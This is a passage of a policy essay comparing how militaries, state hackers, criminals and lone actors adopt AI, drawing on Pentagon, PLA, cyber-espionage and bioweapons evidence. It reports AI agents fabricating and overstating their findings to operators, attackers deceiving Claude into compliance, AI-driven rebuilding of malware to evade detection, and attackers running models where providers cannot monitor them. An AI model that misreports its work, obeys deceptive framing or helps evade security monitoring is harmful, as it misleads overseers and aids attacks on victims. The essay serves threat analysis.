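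Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained lasting economic power by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, rather than by dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this to America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could put new machine tools to work across manufacturing. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit," he argues that observers overrate the country's technological power if they count its research and patents but ignore how slowly new technologies spread through its economy.

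Ding's theory is about the productivity of whole economies over decades. It gives a reason to doubt that the country with the best AI laboratory will also have the most effective army. But a covert operation may need only one competent team, and a single office can use AI well even while AI spreads slowly through the country's factories and regiments. Ding's evidence therefore cannot show that every part of a state will be slow to adopt AI.

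### The US armed forces

The Pentagon provides commercial AI to its staff mainly through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Few organisations have given a new tool to so many people so quickly. The number does not show how often they use it or whether their work has changed, so it is evidence of what Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment, but not of diffusion.

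Procurement has been slower than the number of users suggests. The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025, but OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini on the portal until 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls the integration long-anticipated. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing and was approved for unclassified work. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon aimed to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The wait of more than a year does not directly measure performance against that aim, because it ran from the contracts rather than from any model's release, but it does show that signing a contract was far from enough to give staff access to a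 product.

Classified networks present further obstacles. On 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, ordered a study of how the department can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on these networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists what the advisers will examine: facilities, computing equipment, procurement rules, how companies get accounts and data, and whether one security approval could serve several parts of the department. In his memo, Michael warns that structures "excessively siloed, hierarchical, or hidebound by cumbersome processes" may be inadequate.

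Scattered and inconsistent data also make AI harder for governments to adopt. The Pentagon's central AI office is trying to connect 800 data sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). At the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, inconsistent practices have made information hard to share internally. The agency is now trying to establish one authoritative source for each kind of data, so that staff no longer have to search several systems. A new model does not solve this problem, because it cannot use records it cannot access, and contradictory records may cause it to give wrong answers.

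In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. The office in charge had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always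 followed, report shows* (2026).

These findings could be evidence of either fast or slow adoption. A team that skips monitoring may field its system sooner. But GAO argued that filling the posts would help the Pentagon accelerate AI, since users who lack guidance may hesitate or repeat one another's mistakes. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration would have helped them with problems they faced while the council was not meeting. The most cautious reading is that the Pentagon has been pushing AI into use faster than it has built the staff to check it. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, especially as some were at an early stage.

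Trust affects how people use the systems they receive. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to understand the limits of AI and recognise when not to leave a decision to a machine. Soldiers will be slow to adopt a tool they distrust, even if it is useful, and will get bad results if they quickly adopt a poor one because they trust it.

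### The Chinese armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes less about its use of AI, and no body comparable to GAO reports on it in public, but contract notices provide some evidence. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that the suppliers included many private companies and universities as well as state-owned arms manufacturers. China's military can therefore buy from a broad civilian industry, as the Pentagon does. The contracts don't show whether the products reached soldiers or worked.

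The PLA can also get AI from open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early open-weight model from the American company Meta into a tool for military intelligence work. Like individuals, they could start from a published model without asking its developer. Reuters did not establish that the PLA had put the tool into service.

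Chinese military writers have described obstacles similar to the American ones. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists, who worried about a shortage of suitable data, weak networks and sensors, and whether commanders could trust AI systems they did not understand. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data. The articles appeared before the latest models, and specialists who want more funding have a reason to stress the gaps. But better language models alone would not supply the missing data or sensors.

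China's leaders have also shown that they can order large changes. In April 2024 they dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which they had created only at the end of 2015 to combine space, cyber and electronic warfare, and replaced it with three smaller forces. Central authority makes such a reorganisation possible, but it does not guarantee that officers will share data or report that a favoured system has failed. In Horowitz's theory, these habits matter as much as the formal structure.

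### Sullivan's case for speed

Sullivan thinks that accounts of bureaucratic delay underestimate the pressure on armed forces to move quickly. His main evidence that competition rewards early use is the Pentagon's AI strategy, in which the department tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. The department also orders a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Sullivan points out that private firms can usually decide when to adopt a technology, while a military unit may lose money for waiting.

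Sullivan cites the 2025 contracts as an example of a government's willingness to pay for projects that may fail. The Pentagon agreed to spend up to $200 million with each of four competing developers instead of choosing one. Those amounts were ceilings, and the department's June 2025 contract notice for OpenAI committed just under $2 million at signing. Later events support Sullivan's point about spreading the risk. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, and by then it had three other suppliers.

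Sullivan's second mechanism is that others bear the consequences of error. He cites Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, where the number of targets identified rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. Those figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, who was describing the war of May 2021. They count the targets the system produced, not how many were correct. Sullivan's legal argument does not depend on errors, because commanders weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so a much longer list of lawful targets can permit much more harm in total. He also describes a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front, where Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer if a weapon fails.

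Secrecy is the third mechanism. Outsiders cannot check the output of a classified targeting system the way judges can catch a legal citation invented by a chatbot. Even the system's users may never learn whether they identified a target correctly. Sullivan cites military research that attributes about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, often because people saw what they expected to see.

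These mechanisms explain why a military might field AI quickly, but they do not show that it will quickly learn to use it well. Without outside correction, a poor system can stay in service for years, and a commander who must use AI to protect a budget may use it only for show. Sullivan's examples also come mostly from open warfare. A state that plans a covert attack cannot shift all the consequences of its errors onto others, because a mistake may reveal who was responsible.

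A single department can adopt AI quickly in some cases and slowly in others. Sullivan notes that the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude when it began operations in Iran in February 2026, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labelled the company a national security risk. Eight months later, Michael ordered his study of the barriers to commercial AI on classified networks. Some units had evidently found a way to use a commercial model in an urgent operation, although the department as a whole still had no routine way to do so.

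### Small units and contractors

A covert unit of twenty people avoids many of the delays described so far. It does not have to train a million users or agree on common data standards. If it works outside official networks, it may not need the approvals that held up ChatGPT. It can download an open-weight model the day it is released and test it on the unit's own task.

The Pentagon's small teams show how much difference this can make. Its GenAI.mil Task Force works directly with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to change their workflows (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). The task force's leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, says his team built an AI agent in a tent beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate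 Policy*). Nobody appears to have checked that figure independently.

Even a small team like Hetrick's depends on the rest of its department. It builds its tools on GenAI.mil and two other department-wide platforms, which took other people years of procurement and data work. To spread a tool, it has to train enthusiasts in other units. A covert team can skip the training if it is the only intended user. But it may still need intelligence about a target from its ministry, and to get it, the team has to deal with the restrictions and incompatible systems that it avoided when it obtained the model.

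Contractors can move quickly for similar reasons. A small company can change its software without waiting for a ministry, and its sponsor can deny involvement. But the sponsor has to choose the contractor, pay it and control what it does. If officials forbid the contractor to send sensitive information to a foreign AI service, it must choose, like a government unit, between an older model it can run privately and a newer one whose developer may be monitoring its use.

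Horowitz's emphasis on youth and experimentation suggests that state-linked hacking groups will adopt AI sooner than the armies or ministries they serve. Google's observations are consistent with this, since the state-linked hackers it tracks were already using AI agents and pooled accounts in early 2026. But these observations are weak evidence of how quickly the average group adopts AI, because Google sees only the groups that already use it.

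How quickly a state adopts AI therefore depends on the task and the organisation, and can vary within a single government. Most of the delays in the American and Chinese evidence will apply to an attack that requires an army to change its doctrine, but hardly any may apply to one that a few specialists can carry out on computers. Where few delays apply, a small state unit can adopt a new model about as soon as a lone actor can, and it also has salaries, legal protection and intelligence that the lone actor lacks.

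## Cyber operations by states, criminals and individuals

States, criminals and lone hackers break into similar computer systems and can use the same AI models, so cyber operations allow the most direct comparison of how much practical obstacles slow each group. The work needs no laboratory and few materials, so the main obstacles are skill, labour, organisation and information about the target. AI eases some of these much more than others.

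### What a state operation needed before AI

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets explains why states struggle to build military cyber forces. More than forty states had set up a cyber command by then, but Smeets argues that governments underestimate how much time and money an effective one takes. He divides the requirements into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

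Smeets considers people the most important requirement. Besides programmers, an operation may need linguists, lawyers, testers, administrators and analysts who understand the target. He thinks outsiders pay too much attention to zero-days, since many intrusions use known flaws that the victim has failed to fix.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, shows how much a cyber operation can require. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

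| Requirement | What it includes | In Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| People | Programmers, analysts, testers, support staff | Experts on Windows, industrial controllers and centrifuges |
| Exploits | Code that uses flaws in software | Four zero-days in Windows |
| Tools | Malware and programs to manage it | Code that changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings |
| Infrastructure | Servers to run the operation, facilities to train and test | Control servers abroad and, reportedly, a test site |
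| Organisation | Command, legal authority, cooperation between agencies | Reportedly years of joint work by two countries |

The control network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the Stuxnet code inside. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence supplied information about the plant and helped to get the malware in. The attackers also had to know which controllers the plant used, how it arranged its centrifuges and what would make them fail. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the code on centrifuges like Iran's at its Dimona nuclear site. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but it went on enriching uranium.

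Today's AI could have shortened the programming for Stuxnet, but the attackers would still have had to find out how a secret plant was laid out and test their code on real centrifuges. Stuxnet was exceptional. Most state operations are espionage against email accounts and office networks, which needs neither a spy nor a test site, and AI can do much more of that work.

### A Chinese espionage campaign run largely by AI agents

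The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims as it found them.

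The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to direct groups of AI agents. They built software that divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave these to the agents and tracked the results over several days. They got the model to comply by lying about who they were and what the work was for. The agents then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The hacking tools were mostly open-source programs, so the group's own contribution was the software that coordinated them.

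People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, one to four hours of machine work required two to ten minutes of human attention. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. At the rates in the first example, one reviewer could keep 6 to 120 such runs going at once.

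The percentage is better evidence that AI saved labour than that it could work without people. Anthropic based it on the pace of activity and the volume of requests, and does not explain how it weighed an hour of automated scanning against ten minutes spent deciding whether to attack a government agency.

The Claude agents also made things up and often overstated what they had found. They reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check the results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

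Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, who had to put up with refusals and invented answers. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had not invented anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the campaign on their own networks. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first claimed thousands of requests per second. The agents actually made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, often several per second.

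Beaumont's point is compatible with Anthropic's report, which also describes the tools as ordinary. Tentler's doubt is harder to dismiss, because nobody outside Anthropic has published the evidence needed to check how independently the agents worked. Later cases make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it. Even if the account is entirely accurate, a state-backed group got into only a handful of its 30 targets.

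### A Russian campaign that rebuilt its own tools

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a second case involving a state, in which Anthropic links a group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian espionage. This agrees with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. This time Anthropic published technical traces.

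The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly ministries, military and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had its own malware for phones and Windows computers, unlike GTG-1002, which relied mostly on public tools. It used AI at every stage, from researching targets and setting up fake websites to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

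The most novel part was how the group used AI to respond when defenders caught its malware. Security products often recognise malware by features of its code, so groups whose tools became known used to have to spend time and money writing new ones. GTG-20006 had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its tools. When one did, the agents kept changing and rebuilding the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can write new detections. The qualification is appropriate because defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to disguise than code.

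The group's operators still chose each target. The security company TrendAI reviewed hacking by four states and likewise found no evidence of Russian campaigns running entirely without human supervision (LBC, *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*).

The group's thefts suggest that it was working for a customer with particular needs. It took the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, parts, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and combined guest records with data from the guests' devices to find people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. In a separate intrusion, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. An ordinary criminal could sell the identity records, but information about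 the drone supply chain is worth most to a country at war with Ukraine.

### Criminals, students and a lone hacktivist

Non-state attackers used AI in much the same way in 2026. Anthropic found several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, an attacker used a single stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. According to Anthropic, operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

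A criminal campaign reported by Google was about as fast. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the company's September report, in which an attacker used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google suspects a financial motive. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems and ran the campaign from there. The six hours therefore exclude the initial break-in, which may have taken much longer.

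In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believes was developed with AI. Several prominent criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login in a popular administration program, but an attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the program's maker about the flaw, and this may have prevented the attack.

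Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are better at noticing than older automated tools. This is only the first case Google has identified, and other attackers may have done the same thing earlier without leaving such obvious signs.

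The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 is harder to classify. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates running an automated operation to find flaws and write exploits. Anthropic identified them as members of a larger group, probably based in Changsha. The group targeted about 50 organisations, took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Thirteen AI agents also collected public material about foreign armed forces on a fixed schedule.

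Anthropic calls this espionage and says that what the group collected matched a state's priorities, but does not say that any government directed it. One student had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group could have been working for a contractor, hoping to impress one, or selling what it found. The case is therefore poor evidence of what people without any state connection can do.

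The clearest case of a lone actor is a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign used stolen access to AI models. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took up to 26 gigabytes of data, including about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacker also found a previously undocumented flaw in website software, used it against at least four sites, and built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

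This success rate, a third of the targets, is higher than GTG-1002's. The two rates cannot be used to compare the attackers' capabilities, because large technology companies and government agencies usually have better defences than a political party's website.

### Has the gap in labour and tools collapsed?

Anthropic concludes from cases like these that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It adds that states now differ from smaller criminal groups mainly in their intentions rather than their sophistication. The cases show that one person can now do work that would recently have needed a team. However, Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse.

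In a larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

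Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. About 69% used it to develop malware or other capabilities, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues found that these 54 accounts had the highest average score of any group they examined. The agents that ran whole operations in the cases above were therefore unusual, at least until March 2026.

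The study also compared users' technical skill with the rest of their risk score and found a correlation of only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. A weak correlation is what we would expect if AI had made skill less important. But the study included only accounts with enough activity to analyse in detail, and unskilled users who achieved nothing are less likely to have left that much activity. If it missed many of these users, skill would look less important than it is. The published results also do not separate state-linked accounts from others or estimate what each user could have done without AI, so they cannot show how far the gap between states and other attackers has closed.

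The security company ESET is more sceptical. Its report on April to September 2026 covers advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for skilled and usually state-linked hacking groups. According to InfoCom's *Τι δείχνει η πρόσφατη έκθεση APT του κέντρου έρευνας της ESET* (2026), ESET found several groups using AI, mainly to speed up laborious tasks such as writing malware and building fake websites. In some cases operators generated code quickly with a model and then adapted it to their own tools. ESET did not find that AI had substantially changed the groups' activity in that period. Its research director, Jean-Ian Boutin, says in *Cyberkrieg folgt geopolitischen Konflikten* that planning, choosing targets and carrying out operations are still mostly manual.

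ESET and Anthropic may both be right, because they are mainly describing different attackers. The groups ESET describes already had programmers and tools, and AI could save them some work without changing what they achieve. Anthropic's claim is about criminals and individuals who used to lack both. If AI helps the weakest attackers most, the gap between them and states can narrow while state operations look much the same. That would match the earlier worked example, in which AI help with planning raised the lone actor's chances far more than the state's. But the Russian campaign shows that a state can also gain a good deal, particularly by replacing tools faster after defenders discover them.

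The evidence is changing quickly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described AI mainly as making hackers more productive. In September it still had not seen hackers use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google had found a system that compared programs before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. The operator, who wrote notes in Russian, was apparently interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google does not say that the operator worked for a state.

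Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to this increase, but the count does not measure its effect. AI produces many exploits that do not work. After two security updates in October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

According to Help Net Security, Google judges that the new attack systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still exploit known flaws that victims have not fixed, but now do so faster and on a larger scale.

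There is some evidence from Britain that criminals have not become as dangerous as states. If they had, they should be causing more of the worst incidents. In April 2026 Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that crime was still the most common threat to most organisations, but that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams handled came directly or indirectly from states. LBC's *Iranian cyber attack on power plant was "warning shot"* adds that the centre deals with about four such incidents a week and that their number has been fairly steady. Horne spoke before most of the 2026 cases became public, so later figures could differ.

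### What AI has not levelled

AI has made labour, tools and speed much more widely available to attackers, but it has done less to reduce the differences in their knowledge of targets, long-term access, ability to cause physical effects and safety from arrest.

**Target intelligence.** A criminal who wants money can scan thousands of companies and attack the weakest, while a state that wants a particular ministry's plans has to get into that ministry or find someone else who holds them. States therefore often have a harder task, but they also have more help from informants, intercepted messages and analysts who know the subject.

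A Russian-speaking criminal group without such help tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that the group stole access keys from a company in the AI industry and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

An intelligence service may want to stay inside a network for years, while a thief can leave once the data is copied. In February 2024, American agencies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access on to other teams after the first intrusions, which a lone attacker has no teams to do. AI has begun to help attackers stay inside networks too. GTG-20006 and the lone hacktivist both used it in campaigns that included ways to keep their access. But capable AI agents are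 too new for anyone to know whether they can help an individual stay hidden for years.

A state can also place people inside its targets. The US Justice Department has described a scheme in which North Korean technology workers used false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. LBC reports that such workers have used AI to write CVs, change their appearance on camera and answer technical questions during interviews, although nobody has shown that AI helped in every case the Justice Department described. A lone actor could use the same tools to get a job, but could hardly hold jobs at that many companies.

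**Physical effects.** In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, after spending months inside the power companies' networks, mostly learning how the companies ran their systems. AI may now shorten that learning, but none of the AI cases above includes a confirmed physical effect. The closest example is a boast by ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

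The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that an attack in July 2026 forced a power plant in Britain to shut down for four days. The government confirmed an incident at a small generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk. Its statement did not name an attacker, but press reports blamed hackers linked to Iran.

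There is no public evidence that AI played any part in this attack. The Irish Times, LBC and ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* do not mention AI, but they also do not explain how the hackers stopped the generator, so the public information does not rule AI out. TrendAI's review includes CyberAv3ngers, a group that American authorities link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment, including questions about electricity in Jordan. No published report connects that research with the British generator.

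Attacks on American water companies at about the same time suggest that simple disruption needs neither AI nor preparation on the scale of Stuxnet. ITPro reports that the attackers changed settings and passwords on industrial controllers that the companies had left reachable from the internet. Several companies could no longer monitor their equipment, and some of it shut down. A competent individual might manage that without AI. Damaging well-protected equipment in a planned way still requires detailed knowledge of the plant and, usually, somewhere to practise.

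State hackers are generally safer from arrest than criminals. Sébastien Raoult, a French member of ShinyHunters, received a three-year prison sentence in the United States in 2024 after Morocco arrested and extradited him. The United States has also charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks including the one on Ukraine's electricity supply, but none of them is known to have stood trial. Criminals whom a government tolerates are also protected as long as they stay in that country.

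AI does not give anyone a government's protection, and using a commercial model can create a new record of a crime. Anthropic passed information about the ShinyHunters affiliates to the authorities. Stolen accounts offer some cover because the activity appears to come from the real owner, but they do not prevent other mistakes. One affiliate left parts of his system exposed and registered a domain name that imitated the French national police.

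### What AI companies cannot see

Nearly everything known about how hackers use AI comes from AI developers and security companies, and each sees only part of an operation. A developer can read what users ask its own models but usually can't see what they do elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, although it thinks attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways. A security company such as ESET has to infer from malware and infected computers whether AI was involved, and a person who edits the code carefully may remove all evidence of it.

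Attackers can also move out of an AI provider's view halfway through an operation. LBC describes an unidentified hacker who used an American AI service to steal passwords and explore a victim's network, then switched to a Chinese one when the American service stopped working reliably.

AI developers cannot observe a state that runs an open-weight model, or one of its own, on its own computers. Google has seen signs that a group linked to China is already avoiding observation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that, during a campaign against American medical institutions, the group ran a model inside cloud systems it had broken into. SiliconANGLE describes this as suspected activity that kept the group's requests away from the monitoring of commercial services. Investigators could still find the group in the systems it had broken into, but a government using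 its own data centre would avoid that risk.

The state groups in Anthropic's reports are those that were willing to send their plans to an American company. Individuals can also avoid doing so, but a state has more reason to keep its methods secret for years. More careful services may have better methods that nobody outside has seen. If so, comparisons based on published cases make states and criminals look more alike than they are. But the hidden operations may be no better, and states may use commercial models because their own are worse.

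Evidence from outside the AI companies' services depends partly on luck. Google learned about the system that wrote and ran exploits without human involvement because its operator had left a server containing configuration files and stolen data open to the internet.

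## What past biological weapons programmes show

Few of the biological weapons programmes that governments ran in the twentieth century produced usable weapons, although some had large budgets, secure laboratories and leading scientists. This suggests that resources alone do not remove the practical obstacles. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have organised such programmes since 1900. Most of the programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale.

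These programmes had small staffs, and the failure of fifty people is weak evidence of what a larger effort could have achieved. Cross and Carus think that governments held back mainly because they saw little military use for biological weapons. The programmes of the Soviet Union, Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo are more informative because their sponsors were determined.

### Three programmes compared

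| | Soviet Union | Iraq | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1928 to at least 1992 | Early work from 1960, main effort 1985 to 1991 | About 1990 to 1995 |
| Staff | Tens of thousands; one count is 65,000 | Far fewer, with no agreed figure | A small team in a cult of thousands |
| Money | No agreed total | About $80 million | Part of about $60 million, which also paid for chemical weapons |
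| Facilities | 40 to 50 sites and an island test range | Several sites, including a purpose-built factory | The cult's own laboratories |
| Result | 13 agents tested, with delivery systems | Filled munitions that worked poorly | No known casualties from biological attacks |

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, shortly before signing the treaty that bans these weapons. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health shared the work with Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for a major war. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

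Estimates of the Soviet programme's size and output differ. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history, gives 65,000 people, including support staff. Cross and Carus say only "tens of thousands". Some accounts repeat a defector's claim that the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of a single agent, whereas Leitenberg's figure of thousands of tons is for what the factories could have made in a crisis. The end date is also uncertain. Russia admitted to an offensive programme that ran until March 1992, but the American and British governments said it was still running that September. Leitenberg writes that no outsider knows whether or when it closed.

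The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq had researched its biological agents adequately and loaded three of them into munitions, but that these munitions were neither effective nor efficient. The group called the years from 1985 to 1991 a period of "near-realization", while other scholars count the programme as a failure because it never produced a working weapon. These descriptions are compatible, because Iraq took only six years to go from a renewed effort to filled munitions but had not solved delivery. War and then UN inspections interrupted the work, so nobody can say what Iraq would have achieved with five more years.

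### Knowledge, secrecy and management

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a biological weapons programme's success depends more on how it organises and manages its work, and on the social setting in which its scientists learn, than on access to materials, equipment and published information. She thinks analysts often look for the wrong obstacle when they focus on access. That focus is sensible for nuclear weapons, because the fuel is scarce and hard to make, but biological supplies have many civilian uses and are easier to obtain. She developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same title. Part of her evidence comes from interviews that she and Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of science and security, held with former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians and managers.

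Even excellent scientists needed years to learn weapons work. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s and staffed with some of the country's best virologists. They had no experience of weapons and spent about five years practising with teachers from an established weapons institute. The American programme started without such teachers. Its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that about two decades passed before they felt they understood their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

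Much of this skill belongs to teams rather than individuals, which makes it hard to transfer. After one Soviet institute designed a weapon, it sent a second institute a sample and the full documentation, which ran to 400 pages. Both institutes worked for the same government and had no police to fear, but the second tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. Its managers then asked the designers to come and help, and the joint effort took another three years, for a total of five. The final product differed from the original.

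Secrecy makes sharing harder still, because covert programmes keep their scientists apart to prevent leaks. A scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved the same problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy affects appointments, because a government that fears defectors prefers loyal people to competent ones. In Iraq, loyalists replaced many of the qualified scientists who had started the programme. In South Africa, a dentist loyal to the programme's director ran one of the facilities.

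Political interference did further damage. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to reviewers of her book and points out that Stalin and his favoured agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, eliminated many competent Soviet scientists. Later, the security service, the Communist Party and the state-controlled trade unions kept representatives in every facility. Rigid central planning rewarded people for following procedure rather than solving problems, and some scientists faked results.

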